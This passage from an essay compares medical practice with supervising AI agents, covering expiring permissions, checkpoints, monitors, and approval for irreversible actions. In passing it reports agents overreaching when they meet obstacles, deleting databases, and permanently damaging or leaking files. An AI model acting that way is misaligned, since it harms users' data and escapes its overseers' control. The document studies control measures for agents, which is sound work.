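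The difficulty is predicting what a task will need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a program's estimate can be too narrow or too broad. If it is too narrow, the agent meets an obstacle, and agents sometimes respond to obstacles by overreaching. A trial of expiry would therefore have to count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as prevented damage, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends. Expiry is easy to try but remains untested.

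### How patients and agents differ

An agent's files can routinely be copied before a change and restored if the change goes badly. A physician can't do this with a patient, so restoring an earlier state is far more useful for agents than withdrawing a drug is in medicine. Copies also make it safer to wait before intervening, because a supervisor who waits too long can still return to the moment of the error. They also let experiments use fewer tasks. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point change in success takes 56 tasks if they compare stopping rules on the same recorded runs, but about 1,200 with separate runs.

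Repeated runs still vary, as Kraishan also found. Zhuang and colleagues ran every combination of task, model and method three times, and all three runs had the same outcome in only 74.7% of cases, so one successful rerun is weak evidence that a correction worked.

Agents act quickly, so waiting two or three steps for one to recover may take only seconds, whereas the men in ProtecT waited years. But an agent can also delete a database in seconds. A review every few steps would come too late, and the monitor developed by Chen and colleagues can't stop a run before step 50. Speed therefore weakens every practice that relies on somebody noticing a problem in time. It favors practices already in place when the agent acts, such as narrow permissions, approval for a few irreversible commands, and a delay before deletions take effect.

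Another difference is that the body can heal itself. Ankles that swell because of a drug may recover once the patient stops taking it, but stopping an agent does not restore the files it deleted. Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were permanent and another 29% took considerable effort to repair. In software, removing the cause must therefore be combined with restoring the earlier state, and may achieve little without a backup. Errors in an agent's reasoning, however, can disappear as the agent continues, which is why waiting has some promise.

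Clinicians and models also have different motives for doing too much. Fees and fear of lawsuits can encourage clinicians to provide extra care, but a model has no income or legal liability. Training can reward a model for continuing to act, but this happens before anyone uses the model, and developers can change the rewards for every copy at once. This is a reason to favor changing the training over copying remedies such as payment reform and staff education.

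Some early evidence suggests that training can help. Yang and colleagues trained an agent to stop once its tests had passed twice on the same code. Over six training runs, this cut the cost by 30% and lowered success by 1.2 points, though the true loss is uncertain. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes rewards that take a stated budget into account. No experiment appears to compare the effect of such rewards with that of fees or lawsuits. The closest match to a fee may be outside the model, since a company that charges by the token earns more from longer runs.

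| Clinical practice | Agent counterpart | Judgment | Effect of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip an unneeded first test | State what the task allows | Supported | Strengthened by speed |
| Skip tests that won't change the plan | Stop when the agent's own tests pass | Plausible | Easier to test on recorded runs |
| Add context to a report | Explain the error and the next step | Supported for visible errors | Little affected |
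| Monitor before treating | Let the agent try to recover | Plausible if reversible, otherwise unsuitable | Strengthened by copies, weakened by permanent damage |
| Treat only above a threshold | Stop a run after persistent warning signs | Supported for saving cost | Weakened by speed |
| Give treatment an end date | Limit steps or tokens | Supported for saving cost | Weakened by damage left halfway |
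| Reassess at a set time | Scheduled review | Supported in simulations | Weakened by speed |
| Withdraw the drug that caused the problem | Return to a checkpoint | Supported if everything can be restored | Strengthened by copies, dependent on backups |
| Ask for consent before surgery | Approval before irreversible actions | Plausible | Strengthened by speed, weakened by frequent prompts |
| Let a prescription lapse | Permissions that expire | Untested | Strengthened by speed |
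| Change fees and legal incentives | Change training rewards | Plausible | No exact counterpart |
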